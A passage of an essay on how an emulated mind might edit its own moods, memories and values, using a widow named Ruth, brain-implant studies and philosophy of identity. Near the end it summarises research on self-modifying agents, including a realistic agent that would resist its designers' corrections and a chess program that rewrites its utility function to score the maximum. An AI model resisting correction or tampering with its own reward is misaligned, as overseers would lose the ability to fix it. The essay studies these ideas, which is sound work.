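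In 2021, the UCSF group reported on Sarah, a 36-year-old woman who had been depressed since childhood. They found a pattern of brain activity that appeared when her symptoms were bad and a place where stimulation relieved them, then implanted a device that stimulated that place when it detected the pattern. Each pulse lasted six seconds, according to The Swaddle's *Brain Implant Offers Hope For Treatment‑Resistant Depression*. Sarah said that her old thoughts still came up, but now "the cycle stops". Weiler, writing for UCSF, quotes a researcher as saying that the effects of stimulating different areas were reproducible but depended on the patient's state at the time. A mood dial that worked like this would affect Ruth differently on a bad night than on a good morning.

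The newest results are striking but weak as evidence. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 study, doctors adjusted the current about every two weeks, so the loop was not closed. Half of the 26 patients responded and nine went into remission, but in that phase everyone knew they were getting the treatment. The study also identified a signal that self-adjusting devices could follow. In ten patients whom the team recorded repeatedly, the slow rhythm in the bed nucleus correlated moderately with their depression scores (0.42).

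In November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University announced DeepAxtiv, a closed-loop brain implant for severe depression. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients responded within one to eight weeks and five went into remission. A Vietnamese news report, Báo Mới's *Thiết bị cấy ghép não điều trị trầm cảm nặng hứa hẹn*, defines a response as a fall of more than half in a patient's score on the 52-point Hamilton depression scale, and remission as a score of 7 or less. There was no control group, and the team had not published a paper. The best evidence comes from a 30-year-old woman whose symptoms changed markedly when the stimulation was turned off and eased when it was turned back on. Inside BCI notes that nobody reported keeping her unaware of whether it was on, so her expectations could have played a part.

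A review of closed-loop implants for psychiatric illness, *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, found only five studies published between 2021 and 2024, with one to five participants each. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a trial that will provide a stronger test. Its final stage compares closed-loop stimulation with pulses on a fixed timetable, without telling patients which they are getting, which would show whether adjusting stimulation to brain activity adds any benefit.

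A closed loop would work like a thermostat for Ruth's feelings, and she would have to choose what it measured. In the *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, Valerie Voon's group reports on nine people with Parkinson's disease who played a gambling game. When a certain rhythm in a deep part of the brain crossed a threshold, the implant sent a one-second pulse, and the players took fewer risks than they did without it. Ruth might install a closed loop to control her mood and find that it also changed her decisions. The same proceedings describe how the signal that guides movement treatment in Parkinson's disease can drift over weeks beyond the limits the doctors set, so that the implant gives the wrong amount of current. Ruth's settings could also stop working as she intended within a few months.

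### Bliss that still responds to events

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, first published online in 1995, the philosopher David Pearce argues that biotechnology should be used to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He proposes "gradients" of well-being rather than constant bliss. People would still have better and worse days, but the worst would feel better than the best days do now, and they could still tell from their feelings what was good or bad for them.

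In the formula, Pearce would raise b and leave the pushes alone. That is harder than giving Ruth more of some chemical. A living brain responds less to each repeated dose, and when the doses stop, its mood swings the other way, which is how Gómez-Emilsson explains the misery that follows heavy use of stimulants or opioids. A faithful emulation would do the same. To raise her usual mood for good, Ruth would have to change whatever her brain regulates itself towards, and nobody knows where in the brain that is.

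If she managed it, she might still face the usual objections to bliss, one of which is that a blissful person has no reason to do anything. This objection is much weaker against Pearce's proposal than against wireheading. A rat that can press a lever to stimulate its own brain's reward system neglects its food, but a person with graded bliss would still find some evenings better than others and could choose accordingly. The brain's reward learning also depends largely on the difference between what a person expected and what she got, and that difference remains if both rise together.

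However, it may reach the upper limit of what a brain can feel. Suppose Ruth's brain can't produce feelings above +10, so she squeezes the whole range from −10 to +10 into the range from +5 to +10. Two evenings that used to differ by 2 points now differ by half a point. If her rating of each evening has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, she used to pick the better evening about 92% of the time and now picks it about 64% of the time. If the error shrinks along with the range, she picks the better evening as often as before. Pearce would rather extend the scale upwards, which would avoid the problem, but neurons have a maximum firing rate, and it is unknown how much higher human feeling could go.

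Another objection is that pain and fear interrupt people for their own good. In 2019, Abdella Habib and colleagues described a 66-year-old Scottish woman with a rare genetic make-up who had felt almost no pain all her life and had the lowest possible scores on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She had had a career and a family, so a person this cheerful can live a full life, but she had often burned or cut herself without noticing. For an emulation in a virtual body, losing the feelings that warn of other people's troubles would matter more than losing the warning of physical injury.

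The surveys about a pleasure pill raised the question of whether feelings should fit the facts, and here Pearce's answer is least convincing. If Ruth's moods could only range from +5 to +10, Tom's death would have taken her from +8 to +5.5. She would know that it was the worst thing that had ever happened to her, yet she would feel as good as she used to on a pleasant afternoon. If grief only has to register a loss as greater than other losses, hers would do so perfectly. Many people think that it also has to hurt, and that a widow who feels fine has failed to take in what she lost. Pearce can fairly ask whom the pain helps, since it doesn't help Tom. Ruth might answer that she isn't grieving to help anyone, and that the pain is part of how she loves him now that he is dead. People who agree with her have a reason to refuse Pearce's offer, though others may have none.

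### Damping grief for a day and for good

If Ruth only wants to get through a dinner, she could lower a few quantities in her state for six hours and then let them return. Which ones she should lower depends on what hurts. In 2008, Mary-Frances O'Connor and colleagues scanned 23 women who had lost a mother or sister to breast cancer. In the 11 with prolonged, disabling grief, reminders of the dead woman activated the nucleus accumbens, and the more a woman yearned, the stronger the activity was. The study was small and could not show causation, but it suggests that yearning is partly a kind of wanting, directed at someone who is gone. If so, Ruth might turn the wanting down for an evening and keep her fondness for Tom. She might also lose interest in going to the dinner, since the same system makes people want other things.

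James Warner and colleagues (2001) ran the nearest human test, giving 30 recently bereaved people either diazepam or a placebo to take when they needed it. Both groups grieved in much the same way over the following months. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and diazepam calms people generally rather than acting on grief specifically. Still, the result doesn't support the common fear that a few easier days will disrupt later mourning.

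Ruth would know throughout the dinner that Tom was dead, and she could still leave if his mother needed her. She would be wise not to make large decisions that evening, such as selling the house, because something that dampens sorrow may also change how she weighs a loss. The greater danger is that she could come to do this at every dinner, forming the habit one use at a time, as Portenoy's patient did with her dial.

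Permanently damping grief means changing an affective setting, so Ruth would also grieve less for her friends and anyone she came to love later. The closest human evidence again comes from drugs. In Guy Goodwin and colleagues' 2017 survey of 669 people on antidepressants, 46% reported some emotional blunting. Depression can also blunt emotions, so the drugs may not have caused all of it. But in 2023, Christelle Langley and colleagues gave 66 healthy volunteers either an SSRI or a placebo for at least three weeks. In a learning task, rewards and penalties influenced the choices of those on the SSRI less, and depression can't explain the difference because none of the volunteers was depressed.

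A man named Wu, who had been depressed since middle school, wanted to escape the kind of numbness Ruth is considering. SHINE's *Brain-computer interface center treats patients with serious depression* reports that he couldn't even cry when his grandmother died. When doctors in Shanghai switched on his stimulator, he cried immediately, and he described this as having emotions again. He was speaking to reporters about a treatment that had helped him, and he had lived with numbness for years before he judged it. Ruth has never experienced it, and feeling nothing may look like rest to her now.

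Ruth might prefer to set a floor. The software would do nothing on most days and act only if her mood fell below −6, just as Sarah's implant acts only when it detects its signal. Ruth would still grieve, but she would be spared the worst nights. However, her mood could fall to −7 because she had stopped sleeping and saw no future, or because it was Tom's birthday and she had been reading his letters. Software that measured only how low she felt would respond the same way on both nights, unless she had set it in advance not to act on the birthday.

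## Changing one's memories, abilities and values

A lower limit on Ruth's mood would spare her the worst nights, but she would still love Tom as much as ever. At the sixth degree of control, she could change that love, along with her memories, abilities and values. After such an edit, she might no longer want what she had wanted when she ordered it, so it would be hard to say whether the edit had worked.

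### Adding, removing, replacing and merging

Ruth could add something to her mind, such as the ability to play the cello. Brains are fairly good at using additions. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, cite an experiment on mice, whose eyes normally have two kinds of colour pigment. Mice born with a gene for a third pigment could use it to see more colours, although nobody had redesigned their brains. A skill copied from a cellist would need more adjustment, because the cellist's brain learned to move different arms.

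Removing something cleanly is harder. A memory depends on the strengths of many synapses, and each synapse helps to store many memories. Ruth's love for Tom also affects which jokes she laughs at and why she keeps an ugly lamp. Removing every trace of it would also remove some of her sense of humour, while a lighter edit might leave her crying over the lamp without knowing why. She could instead replace the love with something else, perhaps a passion for sailing, which would fill her evenings but make it harder to notice that anything was missing.

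She could also merge with another mind. She can't merge with Tom, but she could merge with his brother if he were an emulation too. In a limited version that Sotala and Valpola describe, the brother would copy his memories of Tom's childhood into her brain, and she would go on thinking her own thoughts. In the most extreme version, the two brains would become a single mind. Sotala and Valpola compare this to reversing a split-brain operation, in which surgeons cut the 200 to 250 million fibres joining the brain's two halves. After the operation, each half seems to have its own knowledge and preferences, though researchers still dispute whether the patient has two minds.

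Sotala and Valpola base their explanation of merging on competition within the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In each area, rival interpretations of the input compete, and signals from other areas influence which one wins, so most of the cortex settles on the same object at any moment. Two brains with enough connections between them, probably millions at least, would settle on the same object and so share one focus of attention. In software, linking one of Ruth's neurons to one of the brother's might be no different from linking two of her own. But the brains would still have to learn what each other's signals meant. They expect even a purpose-built artificial extension of the brain to need days of such learning, and more likely months or years.

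The merged person would remember Tom both as a husband and as a brother, and it is hard to guess which kind of love would survive. Merging could create preferences that neither mind had before. It could also expose a hidden disagreement, as when two communists merge and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. The merged minds could separate again, but each would lose access to whatever the other's brain had stored.

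### How many edits would work

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects most of this to stay out of reach. He assumes that people learn to copy brains well before they understand them, so nobody in his economy of emulations can usefully reorganise an emulated mind beyond "a limited set of tweaks". His scenario still allows for a thousand useful tweaks. It also allows for shallow mind-reading, in which one emulation puts parts of her brain into the same state as the matching parts of someone else's.

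Several edits to the simulated fly had a far larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, which supports Hanson's caution. A thousand tweaks make 499,500 possible pairs, so Ruth could know that each tweak was safe by itself and still know very little about combining them.

But emulations might also help researchers to understand brains faster than Hanson assumes. Researchers could record every quantity in an emulated brain and run the same moment again with one thing changed, which is impossible with a living brain. The brain might also do much of the work of adapting to a change. Sotala and Valpola argue that most of the cortex uses variations of a single learning procedure. If so, an engineer could attach a new part without fully understanding it and let the brain learn to use it. That would help Ruth play the cello, but it wouldn't help her stop loving Tom, because somebody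 would still have to know what to remove. The clearest evidence against Hanson would be an edit that removed one emotional attachment from each of several people and had only the side effects its designers had predicted.

### Peer's changing passions

Fiction can ignore these obstacles. Peer, the Copy in Egan's *Permutation City* who turned his back on the outside world, lets his exoself replace his passions at random intervals, typically decades apart. At one point he is making table legs on a lathe, has 162,329 of them in a warehouse and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He no longer cares about his earlier passions, which led him to prove new results in mathematics, write more than three hundred comic operas and study the brain for sixty-seven years. He has made a few things permanent, including his interest in his companion, Kate, though he hasn't seen her for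 almost a decade.

Kate thinks Peer should choose his interests more carefully, or let himself get bored and move on. He replies that with a narrower range he would soon start repeating himself. He also tells her that her long spells of dissatisfaction are a choice, as arbitrary as anything he imposes on himself.

Peer's passion for table legs is his own by Frankfurt's tests, because he wants to have it and feels no unease about it. The exoself may have removed any unease when it installed the passion, but Peer also approved the whole scheme in advance and still defends it. Christman's and Mele's historical conditions lead to much the same conclusion. Peer designed the process and doesn't resist it, and although it bypasses his judgement, he arranged for it to do so. The main doubt is that he agreed to a random draw without knowing what it would produce. That is weak consent to making table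 legs, and it would seem weaker still if the draw had given him a taste for cruelty.

The endorsement and historical accounts disagree more clearly about his next change. The exoself gives Peer a passion for beetles, but memories of his other lives distract him from it. He invents a biography for a Victorian entomologist, Sir William Baxter, and lives as him with no memory of being Peer. Baxter passes Frankfurt's tests because he loves beetles without reservation. He may well fail Christman's, because a Victorian gentleman would probably object if he found out that software had recently made up his childhood. Mele's exception covers Baxter only if he is the same person as Peer, who arranged the change. After four weeks, a message from Kate brings Peer back, and he looks at Baxter's unfinished drawing and finds that beetles no longer interest him.

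Some philosophers would call this concern with history a mistake. The blog Rationally Speaking (2013) reports Adam Elga's view that the source of a preference doesn't matter in itself. A man who learns that an assassin has given him a taste for whatever glass of water is on his desk should hesitate, because the water may be poisoned. The draw that gave Peer his interest in the lathe gives him no similar reason to avoid making table legs. Philosophy Talk's *Why Not Change Your Core Self?* points out that ordinary people don't usually reason their way into their preferences either, and just discover, for example, that olives taste bad to them. Having had a trait for a long time isn't enough reason to keep it, since someone who has slept badly since childhood would happily give that up.

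These points are a better defence of the randomness of Peer's passions than of his habit of replacing nearly all of them at once. A new taste normally has to compete with old ones. A woman who takes up poker, for example, may give it up because she also cares about her savings. By the time Peer gets a new passion, he has lost most of the interests that could have competed with it. His love for Kate is an exception, and it does get him away from the lathe when she calls.

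### Choosing tastes without any tastes

Peer leaves the choice of his passions to chance, but Mark, the narrator of *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (Egan, 1997), gets to make that choice himself. From the age of twelve, he is almost constantly happy because of a brain tumour. The treatment destroys his capacity for pleasure along with the tumour, and he is severely depressed for eighteen years. Surgeons then give him an implant modelled on the brains of four thousand other people. He now enjoys nearly everything, because between them those people did. The review blog Casual Debris (2022) explains that software lets him control what triggers his moods, and how strongly.

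Suppose Mark has to decide how much to enjoy string quartets and how much to enjoy football. Normally he would consult his tastes, but those are what he is setting. He could pick the settings that give him the most enjoyment, but then he would turn everything up to the maximum. He would be back to loving everything equally, with no reason to listen to a quartet instead of watching a match.

Mark can rely on more than his tastes, because he still has beliefs about what is worth doing. He also remembers loving books about particle physics and the evolution of galaxies as a boy, so he might start by turning up his enjoyment of physics. The tumour may explain why he loved those books, but it made him happy about almost everything, so by Elga's reasoning its influence is no evidence against physics in particular.

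Agnes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* describes how people acquire new values. For example, someone takes a class in classical music because she dimly senses that there is something in it she can't hear yet. She knows that her grasp of the music's value is poor, and she works to improve it. If she succeeds, she will better understand why it was worth the effort. So her reason for changing comes partly from a value she already half appreciates.

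Mark could copy this method by slightly turning up his enjoyment of quartets, listening for a month and then deciding whether to go on. But his dial would make any music more enjoyable, good or bad, whereas Callard's student enjoys the music more because she hears more in it. Mark would do better to leave the dial alone and improve his ability to follow four instruments at once, since he might then come to enjoy quartets if there is something in them worth hearing.

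Mark could also accept an arbitrary starting point. Near the end of the story, he reflects that everyone has to build a life from a mixture of inheritance and chance, and that he has only had to face the details more starkly. This is a good reply as long as he can correct his first choice. He could toss a coin between physics and football, live with the result for a year, and then choose again based on what he had come to care about. Peer can't do this, because each new draw removes most of what the last one made him care about.

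Unlike Mark, Ruth has a lifetime of tastes and loyalties to choose by, but they might favour a different answer after the edit than before it.

### Weighing the wishes of different selves

In standard decision theory, Ruth would give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. In *The Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul asks how this works for major life choices if the numbers have to represent a person's real beliefs and preferences. Her 2014 book on the subject argues that some choices don't allow this. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. Nobody can know beforehand what being a vampire is like, and becoming one changes what a person wants. Friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but they are judging it by a vampire's standards.

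Ruth could partly overcome her ignorance by listening to other people. If a thousand similar widows had made the edit and were glad of it, she would have little reason to think she would be an exception. But, as with the vampires, she would learn only that women who have stopped loving their husbands are content not to love them.

Paul proposes that people choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become. That suits an expectant parent better than Ruth, who wants relief and may not be curious about who she will be afterwards.

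In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew offers a way to choose when one's values will change. He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group making a joint decision. Each self scores the possible lives by its own values, and the person takes a weighted average of the scores. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for Ruth, whose future self differs between options.

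| Self | Keep the attachment | Delete it | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth before Tom died | 90 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ruth now | 50 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ruth in ten years | 70 | 90 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With the A weights, keeping the attachment scores

0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 70 = 64,

and deleting it scores 2 + 30 + 27 = 59, so Ruth should keep it. With the B weights, keeping scores 62 and deleting scores 67, so she should delete it. Moving a tenth of the weight from the past to the future reverses the decision. If she were unsure how a future self would score a life, she could use an expected score, so Paul's point about ignorance need not stop the calculation.

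Pettigrew doesn't claim that reason dictates a single set of weights. Ruth might wonder why her past self should count at all, since that self is gone and can't be disappointed. But if she had given up a career to move to Tom's town, she might feel that the self who made that sacrifice should still count.

She might also give a future self less weight the less they have in common. Suppose she takes the B weights but cuts the weight of her edited self from 0.4 to 0.1, and raises the other two weights in proportion, to 0.15 and 0.75. Deleting the attachment then scores

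0.15 × 10 + 0.75 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = 55.5,

well below the 62 for keeping it. This has the attraction that Ruth couldn't justify a drastic edit just by making sure she would be delighted with it afterwards. But the same rule would give little weight to an edited self who was miserable, and her misery would be as real as anyone's.

The method also assumes that the selves use the same scale. If the edit made Ruth feel everything more strongly, including her approval of the edit, her later self might honestly give it 1,000 and outvote the others.

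### When a change ends a person

The usual measure of how much two selves have in common comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A later self is psychologically connected to an earlier one if, for example, she remembers the earlier self's experiences, carries out her intentions or still has her beliefs and desires. The two are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. Parfit holds that connectedness and continuity, with the right kind of cause, are what matters in survival, and that connectedness comes in degrees.

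Suppose each of Peer's changes broke a tenth of his remaining connections to his original self. After six changes 53% would be left, and after seven 48%. The eighth Peer would be strongly connected to the seventh, but no longer to the first. At the end of the novel, Peer concludes that he is already an "endless series of people" and decides to turn himself into a population of people who live at the same time. Kate tells him that this would just be dying. Parfit could answer that once they know which connections will remain, there may be no further fact for them to disagree about.

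Merging also challenges the idea that a single person continues over time. Sotala and Valpola imagine Albert and Bob merging into "Albob", who remembers both their lives. Some theories based on psychological continuity would count Albob as both men. Others allow him to be only one of them, or treat him as a new person who replaced them. Albob himself might feel that he is both.

Counting connections gives a favourite colour about as much weight as a moral conviction, which most people wouldn't do. In 2015, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols published a study of 248 people with a relative who had a degenerative brain or nerve disease. Changes in moral character did the most to make a relative seem like a different person, while memory loss had little effect once the researchers accounted for other changes. These results show how families judge identity, which may not be what identity consists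 of, but they suggest that some connections should count more than others.

Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, goes further and argues that a change for the better can preserve a person however radical it is. He builds on Robert Nozick's theory that a person's later self is whoever continues her most closely, if that continuer is close enough. What counts as close enough depends on what the person cares about. Barrette notes that Malcolm X went from petty crime to political leadership, and that his early life remained part of his reasons for what he did later. In contrast, he imagines a Jewish man in the Holocaust who can save his family only by convincing the Nazis that he is one of them. The man can't lie convincingly, so he makes himself a real Nazi and stops caring about his family.

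Barrette thinks that a person survives only valuable changes, and uses this to argue against Parfit's claim that identity is always a matter of degree. Barrette's view seems too strong. People often become worse, and we blame them for it, which would make no sense if the person who became worse no longer existed. But his example does suggest that Parfit's count leaves out a relevant fact, namely whether the person still has the reason for which she changed.

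### Deleting the love for Tom

By Parfit's measure, Ruth would easily survive deleting her attachment to Tom, because she would keep her memories, language, skills and friends. Even if we gave her love for Tom a hundred times the weight of an ordinary preference, she would probably still be strongly connected to the woman she was the day before.

Ruth might find her memories hard to live with, though. In Capgras delusion, a patient recognises his wife's face but insists she is an impostor. In 1997, Hadyn Ellis and colleagues reported that five such patients showed no stronger skin response, a sign of emotional arousal, to familiar faces than to strangers' faces. One explanation is that the patient sees the right face, doesn't feel the usual warmth and concludes that she must be somebody else. Ruth would also recognise Tom's photograph and feel nothing. She would probably not become deluded,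 since some patients with damage to the front of the brain also lack the response but still know who everybody is, but she might feel that she was remembering another woman's marriage.

Whether the edit would achieve its purpose depends largely on why Ruth wanted it. Suppose grief is keeping her in bed when Tom's mother needs looking after. If Ruth loves his mother for her own sake, she could delete her love for Tom and get up to help. But if she cares about his mother only because of Tom, the edit could make her well enough to visit while removing her reason for going. She would then have lost her reason for making the edit, as the man in Barrette's example did.

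Replacing Tom would raise a similar difficulty. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill, imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson in 2006, that replaces all of a married person's desires and commitments with new ones, without effort or side effects. If a good life is one in which many desires are satisfied, Ruth should welcome a pill that replaces her love for Tom with love for someone alive and available. But she wants Tom himself, rather than just any husband she loves, and a satisfied love for another man would not give her any part of that.

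Ruth might not have to remove anything. Since the 1990s, many bereavement researchers have rejected the older idea that mourners must detach from the dead, because plenty of widows stay attached to their husbands while making new friends or marrying again. She could add something small, such as the cello or a closer friendship with Tom's brother, and let it take up some of the time she spends grieving. If she still wanted to delete the attachment a year later, she could at least draw on other things she cared about when deciding.

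## Whether one edit leads to another, and what could stop it

Ruth's other cares can guide her only if her edits don't change them. Suppose she has promised to ring Tom's mother every evening. One night she is tired, doesn't ring and lies awake feeling guilty, so she lowers her setting for guilt a little and goes to sleep. The next evening, missing the call bothers her less, and lowering the setting again would also bother her less. A series of such edits could turn her into someone she would once have been ashamed to become.

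### Guilt with an off switch

R. Scott Bakker's short story *Crash Space* (2015) is about people with this kind of control. Eric Schwitzgebel, the philosopher who commissioned it for a journal, argues from it that guilt can keep people in line only if it is at least partly outside their control. Someone who could switch it off would have little reason to put up with it, and could turn up her pleasure and do as she liked. Guilt and concern for the future would also make her hesitate before lowering them. If she lowered them in a reckless moment, she would have less to stop her from lowering them further, and she might never restore them.

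In *crash space*, a commentary that accompanied the story online, Bakker (2017) argues more broadly that people predict themselves and one another with quick rules of thumb, which work without any knowledge of brains as long as brains stay much as they were when the rules evolved. A "crash space" is a situation where the rules still seem to fit but no longer work. For example, Ruth may assume that anything that doesn't trouble her conscience was probably all right. That is a fair guide for someone who can't adjust her conscience. After the edit it would be a poor one, but she would probably still trust it.

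Bakker thinks that changing our surroundings breaks such rules here and there, while changing our brains alters our relation to everything at once. He suggests that even a widespread ability to erase painful memories could destroy us, though he adds that nobody can know beforehand. Bakker's argument is a good reason to expect surprises from editing a mind, but it doesn't show that they would be disastrous. It also doesn't show that one edit would lead to the next, which Schwitzgebel's argument tries to establish.

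### Where the argument is weak

Guilt does need to be outside our control if it is to work as a penalty. If Ruth rings Tom's mother only to avoid feeling bad afterwards, she has no reason to ring once she can delete the feeling. But she may also ring because Tom's mother is lonely, and switching off Ruth's guilt wouldn't change that. Someone who cares about other people is therefore safer with such a switch than someone who behaves well to avoid guilt. Most people have both motives, and an emulation could also adjust how much it cares.

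Given how Portenoy's patient used her dial, people would probably sometimes lower their guilt on impulse. It is harder to explain why they would then lower it again. In *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*, Yip argues that emotions move people to act by strengthening or weakening the desires they have at that moment. A frightened man, for example, may stop caring for a while about looking brave in front of someone he admires. If guilt works this way, it strengthens both Ruth's wish to ring and her wish to leave the guilt setting alone, so lowering guilt weakens both wishes.

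However, a weaker wish to stop doesn't give Ruth a reason to continue. Once she feels well enough to sleep, nothing is bothering her and she has no motive for another edit. The series continues only if she keeps having a motive. That could be pleasure, if each edit lets her enjoy an evening she would otherwise have spent on the phone. It could also come from the results of the last edit. Suppose Ruth rings less often, and Tom's mother is hurt and tells her so. Ruth then feels a new pang of guilt and turns that down as well. An edit that makes it easier to give in to a nightly temptation is more dangerous than one that gets her through a single bad night.

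People routinely damp their emotions without breaking down. A patient who sits still for the dentist's drill is suppressing fear, but he can still feel fear afterwards. Ordinary methods are weak and tiring, though, and they soon wear off. In the experiments that Webb and colleagues pooled, even rethinking a situation had only a modest effect. Those limits may have kept people from damping their feelings too far, in which case people never needed to evolve a sense of when they had damped a feeling enough. An emulation would no longer have those limits and would still lack that sense.

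Antidepressants are a closer comparison, since they often blunt emotions for months. Patients don't generally ask for more blunting, and some stop taking the drugs because they dislike feeling numb. That counts against the idea that damping emotions always leads to more damping. But the comparison is imperfect, because a doctor sets the dose and no antidepressant acts only on guilt.

A series of edits could also make an emotion stronger each time. If Ruth raised her guilt to make herself ring more reliably, she might then feel too guilty to allow herself any relief, and raise it again whenever she fell short.

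### An illustration with invented numbers

Let s be the shortfall in Ruth's concern for Tom's mother, so that 0 means her usual concern and 1 means none. Suppose that each time she edits herself, the existing shortfall leads her to add a fraction a of it, while complaints from friends, old habits and regret take away a fraction r. Then

next s = s × (1 + a − r).

If a is 0.5, a shortfall of 0.1 develops as follows.

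| | Start | 1st edit | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restoring pull (r = 0) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 1.14 |
| Restoring pull of 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Without a restoring pull, the shortfall grows by half with each edit and passes 1 at the sixth, when no concern would be left. With a pull of 0.7, the factor is 1 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, so the shortfall shrinks. It grows only if a is larger than r. Starting more cautiously helps little without the pull, because an initial shortfall of 0.01 would still pass 1 at the twelfth edit.

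In this model, Schwitzgebel's worry is that the restoring pull comes from the same concern that Ruth is lowering. If the pull is 0.7 × (1 − s), it fades as her concern does, and the factor becomes 0.8 + 0.7s, which is below 1 when s is below about 0.29. A shortfall of 0.2 would gradually disappear, while one of 0.4 would grow until none of her concern was left. Small edits are therefore safe in this version and large ones are not, but Ruth couldn't tell in advance where the tipping point was. Nobody has measured quantities like a and r in anyone.

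Pressure from other people doesn't fade as Ruth comes to care less, because a friend who complains when she stops ringing will keep complaining. She would face much less of this pressure in a private world she had written herself.

### Judging an edit by the values one has now

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would normally protect its goals from change. A goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it, so the system has a reason to preserve it. If Ruth cares about Tom's mother tonight, she should foresee that she will ring less often once she feels less guilty, and so refuse the edit.

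Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a mathematical agent that changes itself only if the change would strictly raise its expected score under its current utility function. Hibbard proved that this agent would not change that function.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* compares three kinds of agent and shows that much depends on how the agent looks ahead.

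| Agent | Whose values score the future? | Whose choices does it expect? | What the paper proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have by then | Its present self's | It can do no better than give itself values that score everything at the maximum |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | Its present self's, as if no edit had happened | Edits make no difference to its expected score, so it may make any of them |
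| Realistic | Its present ones | Those of the self that the edit produces | If it starts out choosing optimally, its later selves also choose optimally by its original values |

The paper illustrates this with a chess program that finds a bug letting it replace its own utility function. Suppose the program scores each moment from 0 to 1 and gives each moment 90% of the weight of the one before. A perfect score for ever then adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the program expects to average 0.6 by playing chess, it expects a total of 6. A hedonistic program would rewrite its function to always return 1, because it would then expect a total of 10. A realistic program would judge the rewrite by the games it would then lose, and reject it. An ignorant program would assume it would play just as well after the rewrite, so it might seriously damage itself by accident.

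Hibbard showed that at least one of his agent's optimal strategies avoids self-modification. The later result is stronger because it covers every optimal strategy for a realistic agent, including those that break ties at random. But it assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do. It also doesn't cover tampering with inputs, so a realistic agent might keep its values and still give itself false observations, like the agents in Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

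Ruth doesn't fit any of these descriptions for long, and might think like all three agents in one evening. She thinks like the hedonistic agent when she chooses an edit because she will be pleased with it afterwards, like the ignorant agent when she assumes she will keep ringing every evening after turning down her guilt, and like the realistic agent when she asks what she would think tonight of the woman she will be next month. Her values also don't form a single fixed function, and she knows far less about what an edit would do than the theorem requires.

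Ruth might not want to be perfectly realistic even if she could. The paper points out that a realistic agent whose designers gave it the wrong goals would resist their attempts to correct it, and would want to stop learning if learning might change its goals. If Ruth's teachers had taught her that grief was a weakness, then as a realistic agent she would defend that lesson against anyone who tried to help her question it.

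### Gandhi and the pills

Even someone who judges every edit by her present values can go wrong if the edits are small. Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that immediately turned him into a murderer, but with 99% of his reluctance he would still be very peaceful, and he could give the money to charity. He decides he can safely take five pills and no more.

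After five pills, though, Gandhi has only 95% of his original reluctance to kill. He would still hate to become a murderer, but he sees little harm in going down to 90%. If each version of him is comfortable with losing another five points, he has no reluctance left after twenty rounds. Each version judged by the values he had at the time, and none approved of that result.

The first Gandhi's mistake was in his prediction, not his values. He judged the future by the values he had then, as the realistic agent does, but he predicted it like the ignorant agent, as if he would still be the one deciding after the fifth pill. If he had foreseen the whole series, he would have refused the first pill unless he had some way to make himself stop. Refusing would have cost him five million dollars that he could perhaps have had safely. For Ruth, refusing would mean never changing a setting, even for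 one dinner.

Alexander proposes a "Schelling fence", a limit that people can hold to because it stands out from the alternatives. He describes playing a computer game late at night, when ten more minutes always seem worth having at midnight, and again at ten past. If he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, then at midnight he can see the choice as stopping or probably playing until morning. Gandhi could swear an oath to stop at five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

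A fence works only while somebody still respects it. The Gandhi at 95% would like to move it to 90%, and could swear just as solemnly to stop there. The friend with the possessions is a better safeguard than the oath, because the pills haven't changed the friend's values.

### What Ulysses had that Ruth lacks

Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. As *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* retells the story, he had his crew tie him to the mast, block their own ears with wax and ignore his pleas until the ship was past. In his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the philosopher Jon Elster used the episode to explain how people who can't rely on being rational later can still act rationally now. In his account, people bind themselves when they do something now to make it more likely that they will act in a certain way later. Binding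 themselves must be easier than resisting the temptation would have been otherwise. It must also start a process in the outside world, so privately resolving to be strong doesn't count.

That last condition is difficult for an emulation to meet. Ulysses could not untie the rope himself, but everything that might restrain Ruth is software, which she can change. A restraint works only if she cannot change it, which usually means that somebody else controls it.

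Ulysses also knew when the danger would end. The ship would pass the island, the crew would untie him, and he would be the same man as before. Ruth has no such endpoint if she binds herself against lowering her guilt, since she may want to lower it for as long as she has it.

Elster returned to the subject in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he lists methods such as imposing delays, removing options and changing one's own preferences. Ruth could use all of these, but changing her preferences is also what she needs protection from.

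### Delays, expiry dates and locks

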